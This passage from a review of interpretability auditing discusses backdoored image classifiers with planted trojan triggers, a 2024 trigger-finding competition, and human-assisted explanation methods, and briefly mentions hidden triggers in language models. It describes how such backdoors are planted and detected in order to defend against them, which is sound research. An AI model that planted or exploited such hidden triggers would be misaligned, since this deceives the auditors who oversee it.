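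The limits of a dataset matter most for the patch and style triggers, since ordinary photographs rarely have the texture of elephant skin. Forks are common, and an auditor with enough photographs of them could notice that the model classifies nearly a third as cicadas, though she would still need a reason to look at forks.

### What 1,000 people recognised

To find out whether the generated pictures revealed the triggers, the researchers recruited ten separate groups of 100 people online. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trigger, each method produced 100 pictures, and participants saw the ten that scored best on the method's own measure. They chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning.

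Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The last column below shows each method's published average, and the other columns show its average over the four triggers of each type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, internal neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
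| CPPN, internal neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, best input | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method reached 47%, and the combination reached 49%. (*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a post about the follow-up contest, calls the combination the best-performing method.) With 100 people per group, the standard error of each result is at most about 5 points, so the survey does not show that combining the methods helped.

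That error accounts only for the choice of people. The choice of triggers probably matters more, because the best single method's scores ranged from 1% on the jaguar style to 99% on the sandwich. If the 12 triggers were a random sample of possible triggers, the spread in scores would imply a standard error of about 11 points for the method's average. A different set of triggers could easily change the ranking of the better methods.

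When the generator was used to find single patches, 98% of people identified the fork trigger, compared with 1% when the same kind of generator was retrained. For the strawberry trigger, the results were 10% and 69%. Choosing the most successful method for each trigger would give an average of 72%. This figure is too optimistic because it relies on choosing the methods after seeing the results, but it suggests that the tenth group often saw useful pictures and could not tell them from the misleading ones.

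### Why the chance rate is a poor guide

Participants can score well above the 12.5% expected from random guessing even when a method's pictures fail to reveal the trigger. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like noise, yet 45% of participants chose the right answer for the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the other options.

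Results near zero have a similar cause. When 1% of people recognise the fork, the pictures have presumably led the rest to choose particular wrong answers. In an audit, such pictures could be worse than none, because the auditor would test the wrong object.

None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers. A pasted patch is a poor way to represent a texture that covers the whole picture, but the two feature visualisation methods aimed at the target class were not limited to patches and did no better. The survey design may also explain part of the difference between styles and objects. Participants chose from words for the objects and from pictures for the patches and styles, and it may be easier to match a picture of a sandwich to the word "sandwich" than to match a texture to one of eight textures.

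The survey measured whether people could recognise a trigger in pictures that researchers had prepared. Participants did not search the network for a trigger or decide whether it had one. No group saw pictures from a network without a trigger, so the survey could not measure false alarms.

### Software as the judge

Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, a model from 2021 that measures how well a picture matches a text or another picture. CLIP's score is its average confidence in the right answer, while the human score is the share of people who chose that answer.

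CLIP did worse than people overall, and its ranking of the methods was very different. It scored highest, 21%, with the Fourier pictures of the target class, which were useless to people, and only 6% with the generator method that helped people most. Anyone who had used CLIP's scores to choose a tool for human auditors would have chosen one of the worst. Newer models may do better with such pictures, but someone would have to check their rankings against people's answers before relying on them.

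### Heat maps with the trigger in view

The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a trigger, an advantage that feature synthesis did not have. They pasted the patches onto 100 photographs, made heat maps for two networks, and calculated how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the patch. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, like the filter in the watermark experiment.

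Most of the methods did not clearly outperform the edge detector. Five, including plain gradients and LIME, did somewhat better on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, so it resembles the test an auditor would run anyway. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to have difficulty with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

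This test had no human participants. A map that marked only the smiley's eyes would also have scored badly, although it might have been enough for a person to spot the trigger. The result still fits the earlier evidence that many heat maps mostly follow the outlines in a picture.

### The competition of 2024

From September 2023 to March 2024, the researchers ran an open competition with the same network. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers showed them to 100 people in the same kind of survey. The prize for beating 49% was $4,000.

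*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. Jieun Yun's team set the new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. They penalised patches that resembled the target class, so that the generator would not simply draw that class, such as a bullfrog. They also compared the predictions of the network containing the planted trigger with those of a network without it, and selected the most effective patches from several training runs.

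Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, instead optimises pixels with very few restrictions, to avoid pictures that look sensible but misrepresent what the network has learned. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that ordinary features of the target class still tended to hide the triggers.

FEUD, the entry from Carnegie Mellon University, combined both approaches. Moore and Shriver explain in the notes to their code that the software first optimises a rough patch, then a second model describes the patch in words, and finally an image generator redraws it using the description. This worked for the green star, which was described as "there is a green star shaped object in the middle of a picture", but the wood grain was described as birds on a tree branch. The jaguar style produced a dog standing in grass, which fits the target class (a breed of dog) better than the trigger.

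The last stage makes the picture look more like the caption, so a mistake in the caption can produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing.

### Testing words instead of drawing pictures

The fourth entry, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, adapts TCAV and does not generate images. It finds a concept's direction in the network's activations from a word instead of a set of example images.

CLIP turns both words and pictures into lists of numbers, and it places a word near the pictures it describes. Nicolson trained a simple linear conversion from CLIP's numbers to the activations of the network under study. To test "fork", the software takes CLIP's numbers for the word, *e*, and converts them into a direction:

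*v* = W*e*

Here W is the conversion. The software then calculates how strongly the score for "cicada" would respond if the activations moved along *v*.

A long list of words ranked this way would begin with ordinary associations of the class. To remove them, Nicolson subtracted each word's score in a clean network from its score in the network with the planted trigger. If "insect" scored 0.8 in both networks and "fork" scored 0.5 in the network with the trigger but 0.1 in the clean one, the differences would be 0 and 0.4, and "fork" would rank first. The competition entry used a list of words from a language model and displayed the five with the largest differences for each class.

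*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) applies the method to chest X-rays as well as ordinary photographs. Collecting labelled medical images for every concept is expensive, but a TextCAVs user can test an idea as soon as she thinks of it. Nicolson, Gal and Noble describe their results as early and the explanations as reasonable.

The method cannot identify a trigger that is missing from its word list, or one that CLIP or the linear conversion represents badly. A particular hospital's tag might well be such a trigger.

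### Four secret triggers

The organisers had also planted four secret triggers. Entrants knew the target classes and could use any means to identify the objects that triggered them, but had only one guess per trigger. The table gives the wrong guesses in full.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team, retrained generator | Right | Right | Right | Right |
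| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Moore's team, FEUD | Right | "Basket" | Right | Right |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | "Christmas tree" |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Right | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |

These triggers were fairly unreliable, working on only 18% to 40% of photographs, but the entrants still found some of them. The mistaken guess of "boxing gloves" is instructive because the target class was "punching bag", which even a network with no trojan could naturally associate with gloves.

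Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with planted triggers to a sound one. This plausibly helped, because the comparison removes associations that the two networks share, but five entries are too few to establish that it explains their success. As with heat maps, though, an auditor will seldom have a sound network for comparison.

### Entrants and crowdworkers

The entrants got 15 of 20 guesses right, or 75%, compared with 49% for the best group in the original survey. The experts who entered and the crowdworkers who were surveyed did different tasks, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

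The entrants had access to the network, so they could generate more pictures, change their method, test a suspected object and wait to guess until they were sure enough. Crowdworkers saw a fixed set of pictures and could not test anything. But they chose from eight options that included the answer, while the entrants had to name the object themselves and had almost no chance of guessing it at random.

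The triggers also differed. All four secret triggers were objects, the easiest type in the survey, while the crowdworkers' average includes styles as well. On objects alone, crowdworkers who saw the combined pictures answered 81% correctly. The entrants also chose to take part, and those who found nothing may not have submitted a guess. A fair comparison would give both groups the same triggers and answer format, and would count everyone who tried.

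Even the entrants had an easier task than an auditor, because they knew that the network had four more triggers and which classes those triggers affected. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have to examine all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 pictures at ten per class. Triggers that work only on one class, like the green star on wallets, would require a separate search for each of 999,000 pairs of classes.

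### Do natural flaws look like planted ones?

Casper and colleagues consider the object triggers the most realistic of the three types. A network that has learned to associate forks with cicadas resembles one that has learned from ordinary photographs to associate forks with food. The organisers of the competition call the benchmark a "basic sanity check" and accept that many real bugs may not be like trojans.

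Networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. A method that fails on this benchmark is therefore unlikely to find subtler flaws of the same kind. It may still be useful for finding other kinds of flaws, and the researchers doubt how much a failure on 12 triggers proves.

Planted triggers are also easier to recognise as flaws. An auditor needs no special knowledge to see that a fork has nothing to do with cicadas. But if a synthesised picture of a wolf contains snow, the snow could be a spurious signal or part of how wolves usually look in photographs. The auditor cannot tell which from the picture alone, and would have to test the model on images of wolves without snow.

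Some of the techniques that helped in the competition could even make natural flaws harder to find. If most photographs of wolves contain snow, a penalty for resembling the target class would tend to remove snow from a picture of a wolf. Subtracting the results of a sound network works only if that network lacks the flaw. Two networks trained on the same photographs would probably both rely on snow, so the subtraction would cancel it out. Nobody tested this in the competition, but it is a reason to doubt that success with planted triggers carries over to spurious signals.

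The benchmark also leaves out attackers who try to hide a trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* deliberately uses objects and textures that the public would recognise, whereas *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) concerned trojans designed to be difficult to detect. Participants in the challenge greatly improved on strong existing methods for detecting trojans and reconstructing their triggers, but people may not be able to interpret a reconstructed trigger.

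### Later work on finding triggers

Some later work concentrates on automatic detection. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the method pushes the picture towards the target class and away from the original class. It follows the gradient

∇ log [ P(target class | *x*) / P(original class | *x*) ]

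where *x* is the unfinished picture. The software does this for every pair of classes, adds some fresh noise at each step, and can work without any clean photographs. It then reports whether the network has a trojan and, if so, supplies the trigger.

An automatic verdict avoids errors from people misreading the images. But because no person interprets them, a high detection rate would not show whether someone could recognise the trigger or explain what was wrong with the network.

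Researchers have also looked for hidden triggers in language models. UNIST (2026), the South Korean university where Yun's team is based, reports that its researchers came second in a 2026 challenge to detect such triggers and reduce their effects. One of the leaders, Saerom Park, had been on the team that set the 2024 record. Text poses a different problem for feature synthesis, because software can make a pixel slightly brighter, but if it shifts a word slightly toward another, the result is no longer a word.

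## Do explanations made with human help reveal more?

In the experiments with hidden triggers, software made the pictures and people then tried to interpret them. People can also take part earlier, by helping to make the explanation that an auditor will read. They can do this in three ways:

- They can name what a display shows, for example by writing "hospital tag" next to the highlighted corner of a radiograph.
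- They can choose what to examine, such as which internal features deserve a closer look or which object to paste into a photograph.
- They can write test inputs, such as a question meant to make a language model fail.

Each kind of help could make flaws easier to find but can also add errors. A confident but wrong label may mislead an auditor more than an unlabelled heat map would, and people who choose what to examine tend to leave out what they do not expect.

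### A fair comparison

To test whether human help reveals more, researchers would need models with known flaws and similar models without them. They would explain each model twice, once automatically and once with human help, and give each version to a separate group of auditors. The auditors should not have helped build the models or the explanations, since anyone who planted a flaw will recognise it in almost any display.

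Two numbers would then describe each group:

hit rate = flawed models whose flaw the auditor names correctly / all flawed models

false-alarm rate = sound models in which the auditor reports a flaw / all sound models

Suppose auditors examine 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones. With automatic explanations, they find 12 of the 20 flaws and wrongly flag 2 of the sound models. With explanations made with human help, they find 14 flaws and wrongly flag 8 sound models. The hit rate rises from 60% to 70%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%, which a study that counted only the flaws found would not measure.

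Another group should get the unlabelled display and as many extra hours as the annotators spent labelling theirs. If these auditors do as well as those with the labelled display, the benefit comes from the extra time. If each auditor examined one flawed model, the study would also need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65%.

The main experiments with human-made explanations each lack at least one part of this design, usually the independent auditors. Some measure the quality of labels people wrote. Others count flaws that the method's makers found, and a few count failures that other people found.

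### Naming the highlighted parts of a picture

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, present a method called SECA, which combines heat maps with human labels. It has five steps:

1. The software makes heat maps for a random sample of images.
2. People draw boxes around the highlighted objects and write a word for each, plus words for its colour, texture or other attributes, such as "cross" and "blue".
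3. The software corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings.
4. It builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each word, which records whether the word applies to the highlighted area.
5. It tests which words, alone or combined, go with which of the model's predictions.

The strength of the link is a standard statistic called Cramér's V. For a word that is either present or absent and a model with two possible outputs, it is

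V = √(χ² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of images and χ² measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Imagine 300 images, half of them classified as sharks and half as tench, a freshwater fish. If people wrote "water" for 120 of the sharks and 30 of the tench, V is 0.6. It would be 0 if the word were equally common for both and 1 if it appeared for every shark and no tench.

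The table lets an auditor check combinations of features, including the absence of a feature, which a single heat map cannot highlight. For a model that separates ambulances from vans, images with neither stripes nor a flashing light were associated with "van", with a V of 0.47.

The researchers planted several flaws to test the method. In a set of pedestrian photographs labelled male or female, they added different date and time stamps to the two classes, or selected the pictures so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away. SECA's output pointed to every planted flaw. When only one class had the time of day stamped on its photographs, "hour" and "minute" had a V of 0.93.

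For these tests, however, the researchers who developed the method wrote the labels themselves, to avoid ambiguities in crowdworkers' work. They also judged whether the output revealed what they had added to the photographs, already knowing what it was. They inferred that the models had learned the flaws because accuracy on the training images was near 100%. Adding the stamps to new photographs and counting the changed predictions would have been better evidence.

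Heat maps can also highlight features that the model ignores, and human labels do not correct these false alarms. If a hospital tag appears mostly in images of arthritic knees and every heat map highlights it, the word "tag" will have a high V for "arthritis" even if the model ignores the tag.

One of SECA's tests compared two models that identify sharks, tench and lobsters. The researchers had trained one model further on these three classes alone, expecting this to make it rely more on the background. They write that water, grass and plates were relevant only for this model. But their detailed results also list water and white plates for the other model, with only slightly weaker links (0.31 for white plates, compared with 0.35 for plates). Perhaps both models used the background, or perhaps the heat maps highlighted it whether or not the models used it. The experiment cannot separate these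 possibilities because it included no model known to ignore the background.

### SECA against an automatic method

Balayn and colleagues also compared SECA with ACE, which finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into patches, groups similar patches, and uses TCAV, the concept test described earlier, to see which groups affect the model's predictions. The user then has to work out what the patches in a group have in common.

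ACE mostly identified colours. For the model with the stronger background flaw, its recognisable groups were "white or light grey" and "white or beige", while SECA listed water, grass, trees and plates. Another of ACE's groups contained grey water, a grey shark's fin and a grey shark's belly, so it could have represented the colour or the animal. Labels like "plate" are more useful than "white" for repairing the training data.

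The human-assisted explanations were more specific than the automatic explanations of the same models. But the researchers decided which of ACE's groups were recognisable and what they represented. An independent auditor might have recognised a plate in patches that the researchers recorded as "white", or might have understood less than they did. Nobody outside the team used either set of explanations to look for a flaw, and the comparison did not measure false alarms.

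### Crowdworkers in place of researchers

In a separate experiment, crowdworkers labelled the fish pictures. Three workers looked at each batch of ten images. Their labels revealed the main background patterns, such as water with sharks and plates with lobsters.

The researchers compared the crowd's labels against their own using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the crowd's significant concepts that matched the researchers', and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found.

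| Detail of the researchers' labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Coarsest | 0.57 | 1.00 |

At the finest level, fewer than half of the crowd's concepts matched the researchers' reference. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish", and some distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin where the researchers had written only "fin". In such cases the crowd's labels were more informative than the reference, so the figures, which measure label quality, may understate it.

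Merging the workers' vocabularies also caused errors. The software grouped a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment because it compared the words without their context.

The level of detail can also change an audit's conclusion. When the labels distinguished the parts of a shark, each part had a V of about 0.65 or less. When the researchers combined the parts, the shark scored 0.83, above the background at 0.74. An auditor who saw only the detailed list might conclude that the model relied mainly on the water. SECA's users can recombine the words, but they have to know that this is worth trying.

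### Judging which features are spurious

SECA has people describe what a highlighted area contains, whereas Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people whether the area belongs to the object. They studied a robust network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. "Robust" means that the network's training included pictures altered to fool it. The internal features of such networks tend to be easier to recognise.

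The software first chose which features people should see. For class *i* and feature *j*, it calculated

importance = average activation of *j* × weight of *j* in the score for *i*

with the average taken over images that the network assigned to the class. It kept the five most important features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in all.

Crowdworkers saw the five images that most activated a feature, heat maps for those images, and copies altered to exaggerate the feature. They also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. The altered copies helped when a heat map was ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if a majority chose either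 of the last two.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. The researchers chose these classes mostly for unusually high or low accuracy, so the proportion may be different in the rest of ImageNet.

A second group of workers checked whether the five images shown for a feature fairly represented the class's 65 training images that activated the feature most, and found that they did in 95% of cases. This is good evidence about the quality of the labels, but it does not show that the features cause errors.

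Singla and Feizi added noise to either the spurious or the genuine parts of pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on a genuine one lowered it by less than 5. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds of noise, and concluded that the networks hardly distinguished genuine from spurious features.

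### Thirteen hours with ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that this kind of evidence is not enough, because noise on a background may lower accuracy without showing that the background alone would make a network choose the wrong class. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when the object is absent. A bird feeder that makes a network more confident about a visible hummingbird may do little damage, and people use such context too, but a network that classifies an empty feeder as "hummingbird" has a fault.

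Their software looks for patterns that vary among the training images of one class. It uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which data vary, and divides the class score exactly into contributions:

F_c(*x*) = α₁(*x*) + α₂(*x*) + … + constant

Each α is one component's contribution to the score for image *x*. A component for "hummingbird" turned out to represent the feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images. For each of the 128 components that varied most, the software started from a grey picture and changed it to raise that component's contribution. It then kept the ten pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class.

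A machine-learning researcher looked at these ten components for every ImageNet class, each with the five training images that activated it most and their heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training images all contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

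The researchers then collected real photographs that showed a spurious feature without the object. Four ImageNet networks classified some of these as the object's class, labelling bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, for example. Human judgement had therefore helped reveal faults in ordinary networks, none of them deliberately planted. The people who found these faults belonged to or worked with the team that built the method, so the result does not show how well an outsider would do with the same pictures.

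The first person judged about 10,000 components, spending an average of 4.5 seconds on each, and the second person checked only the ones the first had marked. This second check could catch some false alarms but not components the first person had missed. Estimating how many were missed would require rechecking a random sample of the unmarked components.

Neither study compared its annotators with an automatic judge. Software had already chosen and drawn the features, and people made decisions such as that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird. An AI model that can interpret pictures might now make many of the same decisions, but agreement with human labels would not be enough to show that auditors find as many flaws with the model's labels as with human ones.

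### Descriptions of single neurons

Early research on the internals of neural networks was largely manual, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers looked at individual neurons and reported what each one seemed to respond to. Later projects collected many such descriptions or had models write them.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, which combines human and automated descriptions. Crowdworkers described the parts of images that most activated individual neurons, and a model trained on these descriptions can describe neurons in other networks without further human labels.

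The researchers used the descriptions to audit networks trained on photographs with obscured faces. They searched for neurons whose descriptions mentioned faces and found some that still responded to faces. This is a sensible use of the descriptions, since searching text is much faster than looking at every neuron's pictures. But the researchers knew what to search for, and they were testing their own method.

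Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI compared human and automatic descriptions of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model, and human contractors described a sample of them. GPT-4 then scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The contractors' descriptions scored higher on average, but both kinds scored poorly.

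The scores do not show what a human reader would learn from the descriptions, or whether either kind would help anyone find a flaw. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may no longer do worse than the contractors.

The experts who checked feature names in DECODE also did better than automatic scores alone. That result was again about label quality, and no auditor used the corrected names to search for a planted flaw.

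### Letting the user define a concept

The person who names a concept can also look for flaws. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) describes ConceptExtract, a tool that reduces the work of collecting examples of a concept. In one demonstration, the software cut each of 200 photographs per class into about 12 patches. A user labelled some patches that showed orange and black stripes, and a small network learned to recognise the rest. The user then corrected the network's high-confidence mistakes.

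Once the small network recognises the stripes, the user can examine how the classifier treats images that contain them. The tool suits someone who has noticed a pattern and wants to follow it up. The paper reports that some of its concepts lowered the classifier's performance. It demonstrates the tool through examples and does not establish that an independent user would think of the right concepts.

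### Attacks designed by hand

Sometimes a person looks at a generated picture and chooses what to test next. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that caused a network to mistake one class for another. They then looked for natural objects that resembled the patches and pasted photographs of those objects into other pictures.

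The patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that a traffic light might work too. When they pasted one into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

This is a good way to check an interpretation, because a real traffic light is very unlikely to contain the hidden pixel patterns that can make a generated patch work. Someone who correctly predicts that the traffic light will work has understood something about the network.

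The researchers made four such attacks and used only ten natural patches for three of them. For each attack, they published the six photographs out of 50 in which the network's confidence in the wrong class rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. The flaws are real, but the makers of the method found them, and the examples show that the attacks can succeed but not how often.

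The paper also suggests automating the search so that people's prior beliefs do not influence the interpretation. A person who sees coloured circles may think of traffic lights and never try billiard balls.

### The same search without people

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, built that automatic version. Their method, SNAFUE, also begins with generated patches. It then searches 265,457 real pictures for ones that produce similar activations in the network, using the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations:

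similarity(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The software keeps the 300 closest pictures, leaving out any that the network would readily assign to the target class. It pastes each one into 50 photographs and selects the ten pictures that raise the target's score most, so no person has to guess what the generated patch resembles.

The researchers knew of nine successful attacks of this kind that people had designed against ImageNet networks after looking at explanations. Three came from the 2021 work on bees and flies, and three from MILAN's developers. SNAFUE found effective pictures for all nine. In most cases the pictures showed features like those in the earlier attacks, but SNAFUE also found some features that people had not reported.

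The automatic search therefore recovered the mistakes that people had exploited, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The nine attacks were the successes in the literature, and people's failed attempts mostly go unpublished. Researchers also chose the nine pairs of classes in advance, so SNAFUE did not have to find pairs worth examining, such as bees and flies. No group of people searched the same pairs with the same time and computing power.

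SNAFUE's advantage is scale. Casper and colleagues ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, far more than anyone would examine by hand. They found, for example, that adding a cat made the network misclassify envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it misclassify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle.

Only 6.9% of the 50,000 pictures it selected fooled the network in at least half of the photographs. The researchers also tested pieces cut from the middle of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those succeeded as often. This is a demanding comparison, since a piece of a tricycle naturally suggests "tricycle", but the low success rate shows that automation did not always produce a reliable attack.

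SNAFUE did much worse when the classes were unrelated. In an experiment with clothing and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 pictures fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. The generated patches usually succeeded on the same task. SNAFUE could be missing suitable pictures, or few natural objects may fool the network in this way. People might do better here, but nobody ran that comparison.

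A person still has to interpret the results. If the ten best pictures contain white animals, white blankets and snow, someone must decide whether the pictures share a colour, a texture or nothing. In the survey of 12 planted triggers, replacing the retrained generator's patches with SNAFUE's real pictures did not clearly help people recognise the triggers.

### Questions that confuse a machine

Changing a sentence can easily alter its meaning or make it ungrammatical, whereas pasting an object into a photograph leaves the rest of the picture intact. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, therefore asked Quizbowl enthusiasts to write test inputs for language systems. In this quiz, each question starts with hard clues and gets easier, and players can answer at any point.

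Writers tried to make questions that people could answer and the computer could not. As they typed, an interface showed the system's top five answers and highlighted the words that had influenced it. The writers worked against a search-based system or a neural network. For the neural network, the importance of a word was approximately the loss of confidence from removing it, which the software calculated as

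importance = (∂*f* / ∂*v*) · *v*

where *f* is the score for the answer and *v* is the list of numbers that represents the word.

Someone writing a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms might begin with a clue that names the archivist Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system answers Brahms at once because Pohl's name appears in the composer's Wikipedia article. The writer then replaces the name with a description of Pohl's job and adds a fact about the tune. The system now answers Chopin, although people who know about Brahms can still follow the clue.

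Altogether, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. A neural network that the writers had never seen answered 32.4% of the first-round questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. The new questions were not simply harder for everyone, since quizbowl players answered 89.7% of a sample of them correctly and 84.2% of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also staged a match against the best Quizbowl system of the time, which had beaten expert players by 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions. A comparable human team beat it by 300 to 30 on questions written to stump the search-based system.

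People who had built neither the systems nor the interface found these failures, so this evidence is closer to an independent audit than the results from SECA or the pasted traffic light. But every writer saw the highlighted words. Experienced question writers might have done as well with only the system's answers, or with no information about the system. The study had no comparison groups working under those conditions, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

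The editing records suggest that the highlights helped in some cases. One writer replaced a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola", which made the system answer "sphere" instead of "conic section". Another kept changing highlighted words, failed to mislead the neural network and gave up. In interviews, several writers said it was most useful to learn which clues other authors had already used too often. One had not realised that a clue about Kraków becoming a free city was so common.

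### From a failed question to a flaw

After a system gives a wrong answer, an auditor still has to find the rule behind it. Wallace and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by what made them difficult, placing some in more than one group.

| Source of difficulty | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Familiar clues in different words | 38% |
| Clues absent from the training data | 26% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% |
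| Familiar clues that must be combined | 15% |
| Clues that suggest the wrong type of answer | 7% |
| Logic or calculation | 5% |

The first group points most clearly to a spurious signal. If a system recognizes suicide from "the taking of one's own life" but not from "self-inflicted method of death", it has learned the wording of past questions. The second group is harder to interpret, since a system may fail simply because it has never encountered the fact.

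The tests also depended on which system the writers could see. Questions written to fool the search-based system also fooled the neural networks, but questions written to fool a neural network hardly affected the search-based system. An auditor who collects failures from one model cannot assume that another shares them, even when both do the same job.

These systems are much older than current language models, so their failures are weak evidence about today's models. The method is still useful for an audit because writers can produce inputs that appear in no dataset, and the auditor can check how the model handles each one without trusting the highlights that inspired it.

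### What human help costs

Balayn and colleagues found that about 300 labelled images were enough for SECA to reproduce the important results from a larger set. Crowdworkers took an average of 28 minutes to label ten images, so labelling 300 images with three workers per image would take 42 hours of work. For concepts with clear patterns (a V above 0.4), about 100 images were enough, which would take 14 hours at the same rate. Their tasks had at most three classes, and tasks with more classes could need considerably more labelling.

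The amount of human work depends heavily on how the task is designed. Neuhaus and colleagues covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 13 hours because software had reduced each class to ten pictures, which the researcher only had to accept or reject. Singla and Feizi needed 5,800 judgements to cover less than a quarter of the classes, but they collected five opinions on each feature, which protects better against one person's mistakes.

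Judging whether a picture shows a feeder is also easier than interpreting a feature in a language model. One person working at the pace of the DECODE experts would need about 330 hours to label all 16,384 features in that tool. Human effort is probably most useful after software has produced a short list, though the auditor then relies on the software to have kept the flaw on that list.

### What annotators expect to see

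People who look at the same pictures often choose different concepts. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 people explored a collection of photographs and made maps of the concepts they found. No concept appeared in every map, and about 60% of the concepts were defined by only one person each, so leaving out any one participant would probably have meant losing some concepts. The participants were organising pictures rather than explaining a model, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single annotator to name concepts.

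Differences between annotators could also be useful, because if one notices animals and another notices photographers' watermarks, an auditor has more to test. Requiring a majority, as *Salient ImageNet* does, reduces false alarms but may discard a correct observation that only one worker made. Auditors would do better to keep the minority opinions as suspicions and test them.

Automatic naming does not avoid the problem, because the software has its own vocabulary. In the same study, researchers checked whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, gave higher scores to the pictures a participant had assigned to a concept. For the typical participant, CLIP did this reasonably well for only about 20% of the concepts. An auditor who relied on CLIP to find pictures of her own concepts would often get the wrong ones.

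Annotators may also see what the class name suggests, such as a bird in a vague shape when they know the picture came out as "hummingbird". One solution is to ask them to describe what they see before revealing the class, then ask whether the feature belongs to it. Singla and Feizi's workers saw the definition of the class beside the feature. They needed it to judge whether the feature belonged to the class, but it could have influenced how they saw the picture.

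### When annotators lack the expertise

Crowdworkers who are new to birds can label them accurately when the task relies on what they can see and offers suitable options. Zeng (2021), in *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, tested 16 members of the public on photographs of birds. They chose descriptions for highlighted parts of a bird, such as the shape of its bill, and were right more than 93% of the time on average. For every task, the most popular description was correct. Zeng did not use the labels to audit a classifier.

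A crowdworker could probably also describe a hospital tag as "letters in the corner", but it takes a radiologist to judge whether a highlighted shadow on the bone is a sign of arthritis. An annotator without medical knowledge may mark a medically important detail as spurious or accept an irrelevant one because it lies on the knee. Majority voting does not help if all five annotators lack the same knowledge.

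Even a radiologist cannot name something the display does not show. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals such as gender or race, which, like the type of scanner, have no location in the picture. To find such a flaw, a person would have to suspect it from knowing the hospital and compare the model's errors across groups of patients or machines.

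## Interfaces for forming and testing hypotheses

An auditor who suspects that a fracture classifier relies on the type of scanner has to find the relevant cases, compare them and run a test that could prove her wrong. An explanation interface can support this work with five parts:

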